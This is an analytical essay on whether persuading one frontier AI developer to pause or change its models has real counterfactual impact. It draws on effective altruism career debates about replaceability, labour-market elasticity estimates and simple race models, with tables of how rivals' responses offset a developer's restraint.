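# Replaceability and the counterfactual impact of influencing one frontier AI developer

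## The argument that a competitor would take its place

Replaceability, in debates about artificial intelligence, is the idea that one company's choices matter less than they appear to, because another company would have produced much the same result. It is an objection to the view that people can influence the long-term future by influencing one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, or the person who runs it. Suppose a campaigner persuades a chief executive to delay releasing a new model for a year, because nobody has finished testing whether it would help people build weapons. Two months after the original release date, a rival releases a model with the same capabilities and no better testing. The public then has those capabilities ten months sooner than the campaigner intended, even though the company did what she asked.

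People who doubt that she achieved much usually have an argument of this shape in mind:

1. The impact of persuading a developer is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise.
2. A capable rival exists.
3. The rival will do what the persuaded developer declines to do.
4. The result will be about as good, or as bad, as if the persuaded developer had done it.

Therefore, persuading the developer changes little.

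The reasoning comes from career advice in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, now use a version of it to explain why they build systems they regard as dangerous. The four premises are separate claims, so someone can accept three and still reject the conclusion because of the fourth. The argument fails in a different way depending on which premise is wrong.

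### How each premise can fail

Premise 1 is closer to a definition than to a claim about AI companies. Counterfactual impact is what happens if someone does a thing, minus what would have happened if they hadn't. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) gives the example of a surgeon who saves a hundred lives but whose counterfactual impact is smaller, since another surgeon would probably have taken the post. Applied strictly, the definition covers the campaigner as well as the company. If the chief executive's own safety staff were about to talk him into the same delay, the campaigner changed nothing, even if no rival existed. The EA Forum's reference entry *Replaceability* raises the same question about fundraising, since the donor might have given the money anyway.

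Some people reject the premise on moral grounds. 80,000 Hours points out that most non-consequentialist theories, which hold that outcomes aren't all that matters, forbid harming a person even when someone else is about to do the same harm. On such a view, a campaigner can ask a company to stop without expecting this to change the outcome.

Measuring counterfactual impact one company at a time can also miss harm that companies cause together. If two companies would each release a dangerous model whether or not the other did, preventing only one release would change nothing. Each company's counterfactual impact is therefore zero, and so is the sum, even though the two companies together caused the harm.

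Whether a capable rival exists depends on which other companies are near the frontier. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time, so the companies that qualify can change as the best models improve. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes how lawmakers who needed a firmer definition used computation thresholds of 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. The definition based on current capability is the relevant one for replaceability, because a company can stay above a legal threshold while falling too far behind to replace another developer.

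As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) listed the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). On 17 November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its combined set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) that Google held the top three places that week on Arena, where users vote between models without knowing who made them. The highest-ranked Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, ranked outside the top twenty in the same report.

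Premise 2 fails when the persuaded developer is so far ahead that nobody can fill the gap soon. The useful quantity is the developer's lead, which is the time its best rival needs to reach the capability that the developer has now. If the lead in the campaigner's case had been five years, the one-year delay would have been a real one-year delay. Leads can also differ from subject to subject. A rival might match a company at writing software and trail it badly in biology, so that the premise holds for one capability and fails for another in the same model. (Something similar happens with jobs. Sometimes, 80,000 Hours notes, the employer can't find anyone else at the salary on offer.)

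Premise 3 is a separate claim because a rival that is able to act may still not do so. People usually expect it to act because the prize is so large. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a popular version of this reasoning in order to dispute it. In that version, nuclear deterrence works because each side can retaliate, but a team that secretly builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work that people can) leaves the other team unable to. On this view, the winner takes everything, so "there is no pause button".

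A version of the same argument about countries is that a state has to develop advanced AI before its geopolitical rivals do, which for the United States means China. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* breaks that argument into premises too. The first is that some AI technology could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Someone who doubts that any such technology is possible has less reason to believe that stopping would be too dangerous for the rivals.

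The research group AI Impacts argues on its blog that many people may be building AI very fast without being in a game where going very fast is each player's best selfish move. The incentives support presuming that the other players won't change course only if they are in such a game. This applies to both companies and countries. Premise 3 therefore fails if the rival also slows down, if it was hurrying mainly to keep up with the company that has now stopped, or if it doesn't want to do the thing any more than the persuaded company does.

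The campaigner's case above leaves open how the rival responds. Observers see only that the first company held back and the second released a model two months later. The second may have planned that date all along and ignored the first company's decision. It may instead have planned to wait six months and hurried when it saw a chance to get ahead, or planned to wait one month and taken longer because it faced less pressure. The public gets the capability in month two in each case, but the cases differ in how soon the rival's next model comes and how much testing it gets.

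Even if the rival does step in, premise 4, that it makes little difference whose model people end up using, can be wrong in either direction. If the rival is more careless, the campaigner has put a worse company in the lead, and her impact is negative. If the rival is more careful, she has done some unintended good. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about careers, that someone in a job that does good can have a negative impact if they perform worse than the person who would otherwise have been hired.

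Even if a rival exactly copies the product that the persuaded company holds back, the world can still look different at the end of the year, because the company will use the engineers and chips meant for the launch on something else. They might go into the unfinished testing, or into the next, more capable model. Similarly, a candidate who misses out on one job takes another, which has its own effects.

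### How much "little" is

Someone who accepts all four premises still needs to estimate how much replaceability reduces the impact of persuasion before concluding that persuasion changes little. 80,000 Hours cautions that the surgeon's case shows only that true impact is smaller than direct impact. It doesn't show how much smaller, and a large impact could be halved and still be large.

For restraint by an AI developer, the missing number is the offset: the share of one developer's restraint that rivals make up. It runs from 0, when they make up none of it, to 1, when they make up all of it. What remains is

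remaining effect = (1 − offset) × direct effect.

The campaigner won a delay of twelve months and the rival made up ten of them, so the offset is 10/12, or about 0.83, and the remaining effect is two months. The conclusion "changes little" also assumes that two months don't matter much, which depends on how people use them. They could matter a lot if testers would have found a serious fault in week six and other people could then have used the finding, but not if nobody was going to look.

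The calculation also works only for effects that can be measured as quantities, such as months of delay. It is not obvious how to apply it when a company changes what its model is like.

### Restraint and content choices

So far the campaigner has asked a company for restraint, which means choosing to slow, pause, withhold or refuse something that a rival could do instead. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI gave an example on 30 November 2026, when they called for tighter rules on advanced AI and cited their companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

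She could have asked for something else. A content choice is a choice about what a developer's own systems are like, such as the values that the developer trains them on or the people whom they obey. Anthropic made a choice of this sort when it turned one underlying model into two products, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to paying subscribers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for it. (The line isn't perfectly clean. Keeping Mythos from the general public is also a way of withholding something, and to that extent it is restraint.)

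The numbered argument fits restraint more naturally than it fits changes to a model's behavior. If a company declines to release a model, a rival can fill the gap. Changing how a model behaves leaves no such gap, because the rival already has its own models, and they go on behaving as before.

A replaceability argument against a content choice needs a different claim. It could claim that the company would have chosen the same design without any campaigner, because customers or regulators wanted it. Or it could claim that customers will leave for a rival whose models lack the feature, so that only a product with few users will have it. Either claim might be true in a given case, but neither follows from a rival's ability to build an equally capable model.

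### Employees, leaders and companies

"Someone else would do it" is also ambiguous about who that someone is. The EA Forum defines the replaceability of a person in a job as the degree to which the role's impact would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. Taken literally, this definition is backwards, because it rates people as more replaceable the more difference their absence would make. For a company, it works better to define replaceability more widely, as the degree to which someone else would have produced the same result.

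Engineers, chief executives and companies are replaced in different ways. When an engineer refuses to work on a project, the company hires another, looking for one who will do the same work. When a chief executive adopts a policy that investors dislike, the board may look for a successor, and may well want one unlike the last. Rivals replace a company by competing for its customers rather than by being appointed, and they may or may not resemble it.

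A campaigner who tries to persuade a chief executive therefore faces two risks: the board might replace the executive, and a rival might fill the gap that the company leaves. A leader can be very hard to replace even when the company is easy to replace, and vice versa. The head of a lab also may not be the person who can slow it down. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, for example, typically get their computing power from a parent company, according to Epoch AI.

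Another question is which result has to stay the same for the argument to hold. It might be when a capability arrives, how safely it arrives, or which values and powers become entrenched afterward.

People who want to shape the long-term future often care most about entrenchment, or lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. A government might cause lock-in by using AI to watch every possible opponent, and a generation of AI systems might cause it by training their successors to share their values. A locked-in value would still be there after a century, when the effects of a two-month delay could no longer be noticeable.

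The counterfactual question here is about contingency, which is the extent to which a feature of the world would not have come about anyway. If every developer would have trained its systems on much the same values, it makes little difference to those values which developer's systems prevail.

Crossing the employee, the leader and the company with the three results gives nine questions that a claim of replaceability might be answering.

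| Who steps aside | When the capability arrives | How safely it arrives | Which values or powers become entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee | Does the project finish on the same date with someone else in the post? | Does the successor test as carefully and object as readily? | Does the successor train the model on the same values? |
| A leader | Does the next chief executive go back to the old schedule? | Does the next chief executive keep the same precautions? | Does the next chief executive give the same people control of the systems? |
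| A company | Does a rival reach the capability at about the same time? | Does the rival's model have safeguards of similar strength? | Do the rival's systems have similar values and obey similar people? |

The answers in a row can differ. In the campaigner's case, a rival came close to replacing the company in terms of the date, and by stipulation it tested its model no better. The story includes no information about the values of the rival's model or whom that model obeys.

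## Replaceability in career choice

Effective altruists developed the idea of replaceability to help people choose between jobs. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who has two job offers. She could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and give away two thirds of it. MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thinks she would do far more good by donating, though most people would call the charity job the ethical one.

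One of his four reasons is that the charity can replace Sophie. Many people want jobs like hers, so if she turns it down, the charity will hire someone else. Suppose she would save ten lives a week and the next candidate would save nine. By taking the job, she saves only one more life a week. Someone would also take the lucrative job if she refused it, but that person would probably give little to charity, so nearly all the good Sophie's donations do wouldn't have happened without her.

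The ten and the nine are only illustrations. For his actual estimate, MacAskill assumes that half the benefit of Sophie's charity work would happen anyway. He also guesses that her donations could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. On these figures, donating does 40 times as much good as the charity job (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5). Without replaceability, the figure would still be 20. Most of the case for donating therefore rests on his other assumptions. 80,000 Hours later called replaceability "a relatively weak argument" for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate.

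### Harmful jobs

Replaceability matters much more to MacAskill's other main claim, that it is often better to donate from a well-paid but morally controversial job than from an innocuous one that pays less. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. The company contributes to climate change, but it would have hired another engineer if she hadn't taken the job, and she is unlikely to cause more emissions than that engineer would have. She might cause fewer, since she cares about emissions. Her taking the job then makes nobody worse off, and her donations make others better off.

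MacAskill compares her to Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who can save nineteen people by killing one person who was going to die anyway. Even Williams, a famous critic of utilitarianism, thought Jim should probably do it. (His complaint was that utilitarians make the choice look easy.)

A trader who speculates on wheat is a harder case. Her replacement would have made different trades, so she causes some poor people to suffer who would otherwise have been fine. MacAskill replies that she foresees this harm without intending it. If she does less harm than her replacement would, he thinks she has a reason to take the job even if she earns no more than she would elsewhere. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do far more good than the harm she causes. He doesn't extend this reasoning to contract killing or child trafficking.

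Critics doubted that the harm could be set aside so easily. A post on the practical-ethics blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre quotes a man who says he spent more than three decades on Wall Street. He argued that the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give more to charity than they had ever made to undo the harm they had caused. He and MacAskill could both be right, since an industry can do enormous harm even if each worker would change almost nothing by staying away. In *The replaceability effect*, an early post about banking, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that if everyone assumes someone else will do the dirty work, they can end up with a result that all of them would have agreed to avoid.

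A job also affects the person who takes it. Williams's other well-known character, George, opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, the factory will hire someone who will pursue the work with far more zeal. If only counterfactual impact mattered, George should accept, but Williams thought George's deepest commitments gave him a strong reason to refuse.

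MacAskill grants this about George but thinks few graduates resemble him. Many have no deep commitment against oil or finance. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A campaigner might hate oil companies because they damage the climate, without noticing that she could do more for the climate by working at one and donating. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but used the money to support Karl Marx's research.

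MacAskill's example of someone in a harmful job is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than anyone else in his place would have. MacAskill challenges people who object to taking harmful jobs to explain why we admire Schindler.

The example is less helpful for ordinary jobs because Schindler was in charge and could make his factories bad at producing munitions. A junior engineer who tried the same would probably lose her job. When people defend taking a harmful post by saying they would behave better in it, their defense depends on how much the post allows them to decide. A chief executive can decide more than almost anyone else in a company.

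MacAskill later became more cautious. He co-wrote 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which argues that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even for someone who expects to be replaceable. It cites concerns about rights and about damage to a person's character and reputation. It also points out that someone who finds an unusually large benefit in a harmful job has probably overestimated it. The article still discusses Schindler, but as someone in an emergency. It reports a rough impression from the philosophical literature that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, though some would require ten times and others more than a thousand.

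### How many jobs one more worker creates

MacAskill's story about the doctor assumes that the charity has a fixed number of posts. In a labour market the number can change, because an extra applicant makes hiring slightly cheaper. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan used the textbook supply and demand model to ask how many more jobs of a given type are created when one more person is willing to do them.

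The answer depends on how strongly employers and other workers react to the wage. Let e_d be the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when the wage falls by one per cent, and let e_s be the percentage of the other workers who leave. These are the sizes of the elasticities of demand and supply. Now add one worker to a market with N jobs. At the old wage there is one worker too many, so the wage falls, by x per cent. Employers create N × e_d × x/100 new jobs, and N × e_s × x/100 of the other workers go elsewhere. The wage stops falling when the new jobs and the departures together make room for one person:

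N × (x/100) × (e_d + e_s) = 1.

The number of new jobs is N × (x/100) × e_d, and substituting from the line above gives

new jobs = e_d / (e_d + e_s).

Suppose the elasticity of labour demand (e_d) is 1, the elasticity of labour supply (e_s) is 2, and one person enters a market with 1,000 jobs that pay $30,000 each. The wage falls by a thirtieth of one per cent, or $10. Employers create one third of a job, and two thirds of a worker leaves. So the newcomer adds one third of a job to the total, and someone else would have done the other two thirds of her work.

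A third of a job makes sense only as an average. Most employers won't notice a $10 change in pay, and most of the time one more applicant will change nothing. But if a thousand extra applicants would change how many people firms hire, then some of them lead a firm to hire more people, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan therefore credits each of them with a thousandth of the combined effect.

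The answer is one half when the two elasticities are equal, less if workers can easily move to another industry, and more if employers react more strongly than workers do. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had no reliable measurements for particular industries, so the figures below are informed guesses.

| Type of work | Extra jobs per extra worker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training places for doctors and barristers in the UK | Close to 0 | The number of places is nearly fixed |
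| Banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Qualified doctors in the UK | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Employers and doctors both react weakly to pay |
| Charity work | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | People who want this work don't leave over a small pay cut |
| Highly specialised posts | Close to 1 | Employers can't find enough suitable people |

Even where economists have tried to measure an elasticity, the range can be wide. One study of nurses put the supply elasticity facing a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and later researchers revised it to 0.1. With e_d = 1, a supply elasticity of 3.8 would give about 0.2 extra jobs, and 0.1 would give about 0.9. (An elasticity for one hospital isn't the same as one for the whole market, so this only shows how sensitive the answer is.)

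If the guess for charities also held for doctors, the doctor would add more than one life a week. If her arrival creates half a job, she displaces half of another worker, who would have saved nine lives a week in a full post, so she adds 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 lives a week. If her arrival creates a whole job, she adds all ten.

Writers disagreed about whether the model applies to specialised jobs at all. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn points out that some firms don't have a set number of vacancies. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, hired as many qualified people as it could find. If someone turned down a job at a firm like that, it would have one fewer employee rather than a replacement. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepted this "threshold hiring" as an exception, and thought it also described GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had openly said it found hiring hard.

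In a comment under Kuhn's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked how firms decide where to set their hiring threshold. A trading firm hires people who will make it money, and a trader makes less when the industry is crowded with good traders. As more people enter finance, each firm will slowly raise its standard, and someone will miss out on a job because of a newcomer, though neither will know it. Christiano concluded that threshold hiring is what the ordinary market model looks like from inside a firm. This seems right for trading, where firms compete for the same profits. It is less convincing for a small organisation with a post that stays empty for a year, since there may not be enough similar candidates to affect its standard.

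Kuhn's other complaint was that hiring decisions are too opaque to work out what would have happened otherwise. Christiano agreed that they are opaque, but didn't think this favours assuming that one more person in a job means one more person doing the work. If nobody knows the details, he argued, the simple economic estimate is still the best starting point. His reply supports using some fraction between zero and one rather than zero itself, and he thought that many or most effective altruists who invoked replaceability were making their analysis worse.

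### The 2015 retraction

In July 2015 Benjamin Todd, the other co-founder of 80,000 Hours, withdrew much of what the organisation had said about replaceability. He had seen people misuse it in two opposite ways: some thought they could ignore the harm done by a job because someone else would do it anyway, and others thought they would achieve little at an excellent charity for the same reason. Both groups were wrong to infer that a job's impact is "little" because it is "less than it appears".

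Todd pointed out that the post might stay unfilled, that the runner-up does good elsewhere, and that the top candidate may be much better than the next one, as organisations that struggle to hire often report. He illustrated the moral objection to harmful jobs by saying that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first.

He also apologised that 80,000 Hours had, in its early days, sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view of replaceability", including the suggestion that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He worried that the idea had put people off working at high-impact organisations (including his own) and thought it might have been better not to draw attention to it. He was less frank in a comment under Kuhn's post, where he said that 80,000 Hours had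 never told people their net impact in a harmful career was zero. In the same comment, he estimated that adding one person to an ordinary job market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs.

Todd kept the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact. He still thought that donations were hard to replace, because few people give away 30 per cent of their income. He also still thought that a journalist who wrote about neglected subjects was producing stories that other journalists wouldn't have written. In both cases the person does something that the likely replacement doesn't want to do.

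That raises a problem for people whose colleagues want the same things as they do. A civil servant working on public health may be fairly sure that the next candidate would have cared about it just as much. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* finds several ways she can still make a difference. She might have a rare skill, or already hold a security clearance when a crisis begins and there is no time for normal hiring. She might take a post that others avoid because of the pay or the danger. She might also have an idea that her colleagues hadn't thought of but all approve of as soon as they hear it.

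Taking a job also affects where the displaced candidates work. If a software developer joins charity A, the runner-up can go to charity B, and the weaker developer whom B would have hired can go to charity C. In terms of MacAskill's doctors, suppose Sophie saves ten lives a week at A where the runner-up would have saved nine. The runner-up saves nine at B in place of someone who would have saved seven, and that person saves seven at C in place of someone who would have saved four. The gains are one, two and three lives, or six a week in total. This equals the ten lives Sophie saves minus the four that the last person in the chain would have saved, so the total gain depends on who finally drops out of charity work and hardly at all on the runner-up at A.

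The chain is a reason for Sophie to join this kind of work, but it's a poor reason to prefer charity A to charity B, because she would have displaced people at B too. A commenter on the same post suggested that a programmer can also have a large counterfactual impact by saving her colleagues time. The post's author replied that this holds only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty, or if the other candidates wouldn't have thought to do the same.

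### Jobs at AI companies

Most of these arguments reappear in advice about whether people who worry about AI should work for the companies building it. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of such jobs, which had no section on replaceability and gave the overall recommendation "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours regarded work that broadly advances AI capabilities as probably harmful, because faster progress leaves less time to deal with the risks. But it thought that many such roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm, and that for someone early in their career, the skills and contacts would usually matter more than the work's direct effects.

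80,000 Hours published a revised version in August 2024 as *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Arden Koehler (2024), who announced the revision, explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. The new text does have a section on replaceability. In it, 80,000 Hours considers the argument that so many people apply to AI companies that one more person doing slightly harmful work makes no real difference, and finds it weak.

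One reason is that an offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person on the list, which is bad if the work is harmful. Another is that high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra employee probably means extra work. The first reason assumes that a new employee replaces somebody and the second that she mostly doesn't, but she makes a difference in either case. The section adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, and that common sense is against doing harmful work yourself even if someone else would do it.

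The section on 80,000 Hours' website still had the same wording in September 2026. The organisation recommended jobs aimed at safety, security or governance to people who suited them. It advised against most other jobs, such as building more powerful models, marketing and fundraising, unless the applicant trusted the company's leadership enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

Salaries are weaker evidence than they seem of how much a researcher affects the pace of the whole industry. Companies that bid against each other for the same researchers will pay a lot for them, and a researcher who turns one company down may join another, which shifts work from the first company to the second. The effect of her refusal on the industry depends on whether she would work outside it instead.

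Some opponents of jobs at frontier AI developers tell engineers never to take one, even to do safety research. They expect the companies to use safety research mainly to improve their products or to justify building larger models. They are also unconvinced by engineers who say it is better for them to have the job than for someone careless to have it. An engineer who says this has to believe that she would advance capabilities no more than the person she displaces, that she would improve safety, and that she couldn't do more good elsewhere, for instance in policy. The belief about capabilities looks doubtful if she was the best candidate for the job.

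Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains why he was leaving a large grant-making organisation after almost seven years to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He separates the question of whether Anthropic is good for the world from the question of whether his own job there would be. He imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the version without it. But he is less sure than he would like to be, and he doesn't treat the answer as decisive for whether to work there. He knows people doing safety work at companies he thinks are much more likely to be harmful, and believes they are right to be there.

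He judges Anthropic's counterfactual impact by comparing the industry with and without the company, but he doesn't offer a model to support the comparison. He was also about to become an employee, and he acknowledges that salary, equity and being around colleagues could distort his views.

Many opponents also think that an insider can't do much to slow AI down, because the most reckless company sets the pace. In effect, they treat a careful company as replaceable, but not the engineer who joins it. If one engineer's labour speeds the industry up, the labour of several thousand engineers at one company should speed it up much more, and the industry should slow down when they stop. The two beliefs are therefore compatible only if rivals react much more strongly to a company's withdrawal than to an engineer's.

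### From workers to companies

That is possible, because the labour-market model depends on conditions that don't hold among AI companies. To begin with, there are only a handful. In a footnote to its review, 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who thinks that people worried about AI risk can work on capabilities without adding much to them. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would be an increase of 1/6,000. But the adviser adds that the argument "doesn't apply to big actors, like significant labs or funders".

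Averages are also less useful when there are few actors. Dividing the effect of a thousand applicants by a thousand gives a sensible estimate for one applicant, because many people face the same choice and their luck evens out. This method doesn't work for one developer's pause, because there are too few developers to average over. Whether a particular rival brings forward its next model may depend on what one executive thinks that week.

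Companies also respond directly to each other's decisions. When Sophie joins a profession, the other workers respond only to the wage, which has moved by a few dollars. A developer's rivals read its announcements and can react by racing to overtake it or by relaxing. 80,000 Hours notes that progress at one AI company might speed up the others by encouraging them to race or by leaking to them, but might also slow them, since the companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment. In the labour model, an extra worker always adds between zero and one job, whatever the elasticities are. The effect of one company slowing down has no such limits, because its rivals might slow down as well or speed up by more than it slowed.

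In the model, workers are also interchangeable, which is a reasonable assumption for someone counting jobs who can't know who the next candidate is. With companies, one can usually name the likely replacements and look at how they behave. When 80,000 Hours revised its review in 2024, the monitoring project AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic its best overall score on avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. Which rival would fill a gap left by Anthropic therefore matters more than whether one would. 80,000 Hours also expects commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike, and if that effect is strong enough, the identity of the replacement will matter less.

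In MacAskill's example, the replacement doctor saves nine lives to Sophie's ten because the charity had many applicants and could pick the next best. There is no similar pool of companies ready to run a frontier laboratory. If one developer gives something up, existing developers have to take it on, with engineers and chips they were using for other things. They may be able to hire some of the engineers the first company no longer needs, in which case its restraint helps them replace it. Or some of those engineers may start their own company, as seven OpenAI employees did in 2021 when they left after disagreements about safety to found Anthropic.

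## How rivals respond when one developer slows

The offset is the share of a developer's restraint that rivals make up for. It depends on how close the rivals already were to that developer and on whether they respond by speeding up or slowing down.

The US Bureau of Land Management once assumed, in effect, that the offset for coal was exactly 1. It had approved leases that would keep open two Wyoming mines, which produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of American coal. The agency argued that refusing the leases wouldn't reduce carbon emissions, because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit appeals court ruled against the agency. The judges found no evidence for this "perfect substitution" and called the assumption irrational, since scarcer coal would cost more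 and people would then burn less of it. The agency itself expected the replacement coal to cost more, and one of its sources included a scenario in which coal cost 52 per cent more and Americans burned 16 per cent less. The court didn't estimate the true offset. It let the leases stand but ordered the agency to redo its analysis.

### A leader that pauses

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of its best rival and stops for d months, while the rival carries on at its usual pace. The best model in the world then stays as it is until the rival catches up, which takes L months. If the leader restarts before that, it is still in front, and everything it produces comes d months late. If it restarts afterwards, the rival has taken over, and the frontier is L months behind where it would have been. So

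delay to the frontier = the smaller of d and L.

If a developer leads its rival by two months and pauses for six, the frontier is delayed by two months and the developer ends up four months behind the rival. The offset is 4/6, or about 0.67, even though the rival hasn't changed its plans.

The delay in that average comes entirely from the first two months of the pause, each of which delays the frontier by a month. The remaining four only put the developer behind its rival. A campaigner who cares only about the date would gain as much from a two-month pause, which leaves the developer level with its rival. She might still want six months if the developer would use them for testing that other companies could learn from.

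A developer that isn't in front can't delay the frontier by pausing, at least in this model. But if it is the leader's closest rival, its pause can lengthen the leader's lead, and the leader can then pause for longer without falling behind.

If the rival reacts by speeding up by a quarter, it makes seven and a half months of ordinary progress in six months, which almost cancels the two-month lead and the pause. The table assumes that the rival returns to its usual pace when the pause ends.

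| Rival's pace during the six-month pause | Delay to the frontier | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| One third of its usual pace | 6 months | 0 |
| 10% slower | 2.6 months | 0.57 |
| Unchanged | 2 months | 0.67 |
| 25% faster | 0.5 months | 0.92 |
| One third faster | None | 1 |
| 50% faster | The frontier arrives a month early | 1.17 |

An offset above 1 means the pause has backfired. The delay can't exceed six months, however much the rival slows, because the developer resumes work after six months.

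The pause model simplifies by treating capability as a single line along which every company moves and by assuming that everyone knows how long the lead is. A developer that overestimates its lead will pause too long and lose its place without meaning to. The model also assumes that the developer restarts at its old speed, but it may restart more slowly if researchers have left, or faster if it has saved up chips and ideas. The rival may also find advancing the frontier harder than catching up to it.

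### Five firms looking for the same breakthrough

Leads matter less when progress depends on a breakthrough that any of several firms might make. Suppose five firms each succeed at a rate of 0.1 a year, so that each has roughly a 10 per cent chance of success in any year, however long it has already been trying. Their combined rate is 0.5 a year, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.5, or two years.

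If one firm gives up, the combined rate falls to 0.4 and the expected wait for the breakthrough rises by half a year to 2.5 years, even though four capable rivals carry on as before.

Four times out of five, though, the firm's departure changes nothing, because one of the others would have been first anyway. In the remaining case the firm would have won, and the world has to wait another 2.5 years on average for somebody else. The average delay across all cases is therefore half a year. The thousand job applicants in the previous section were in a similar position.

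| Who works on the breakthrough | Combined yearly rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| All five firms | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Four firms, at their old rates | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| Four firms, each 25% faster | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Four firms, each 10% slower | 0.36 | About 2.8 years |
| Everyone except a firm that had half the total rate | 0.25 | 4 years |

Restraint is easier to measure here in effort than in months, so the offset is the rate that rivals add divided by the rate that the firm gave up. If the four remaining firms each speed up by a quarter, they add 0.1 in total, which equals the rate the firm gave up, so the offset is 1 and there is no delay. If they each slow by a tenth instead, they remove a further 0.04, so the offset is −0.4 and the firm's departure causes more delay than it would if nobody reacted.

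When a developer that stops has few rivals, each must speed up more to replace its work fully. If five developers work at the same rate and one stops, the other four must each work 25 per cent faster to make up for it. With twenty developers, the remaining nineteen would each need to work only about 5 per cent faster. If the developer that stops was doing half the total work, the others must double their rate.

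A temporary stop has a smaller effect. If one of the five firms stops for a year and nobody reacts, the expected wait rises by about two months.

No firm in the five-firm model can build a lead, because a firm that has worked for years is no closer to success than one that just started. The model also assumes that the firms succeed or fail independently. Real developers draw on the same published research and buy similar chips, so if one finds a problem very hard, the others probably do too. Losing one of five firms then makes less difference than the model implies, because if four firms can't solve a problem, the fifth probably couldn't have either.

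### Why rivals speed up or slow down

The percentages in both tables are assumptions. Economists explain why a rival might react one way or the other by distinguishing strategic substitutes from strategic complements. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) defines firms' efforts as substitutes if, when one firm competes more aggressively, the others gain less from being slightly more aggressive themselves, and as complements if they gain more. For AI developers, being aggressive mostly means going fast. When one of them slows, its rivals speed up if their efforts are substitutes and slow down if they are complements.

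When one developer slows, a rival could plausibly go after the customers and chips that developer leaves behind, or ease off because it faces less pressure.

Knowing that companies compete fiercely, or even how they compete, isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger. Bulow and colleagues found that both patterns can arise whether companies compete by setting prices or quantities. Price competition gives complements when each extra dollar in price reduces sales by the same number, and quantity competition also gives complements if each extra per cent in price reduces sales by the same percentage.

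The predictions of research-race models depend just as much on their assumptions. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) studied firms competing for a prize that goes only to the first to succeed. Each firm commits its research budget at the start. With more rivals, a firm's money is more likely to be wasted, so each firm spends less in equilibrium (when no firm wants to change its budget, given what the others spend). If a rival leaves, each remaining firm spends more.

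Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed the way firms pay. In their model, firms spend money continuously until one of them wins. This reverses the earlier result, so each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals and at a lower rate when one leaves. A firm that wins gives up its place in the race, so its gain from winning is the prize minus the value of that place. When a rival leaves, the place is worth more, so the remaining firms gain less from winning and have less reason to hurry.

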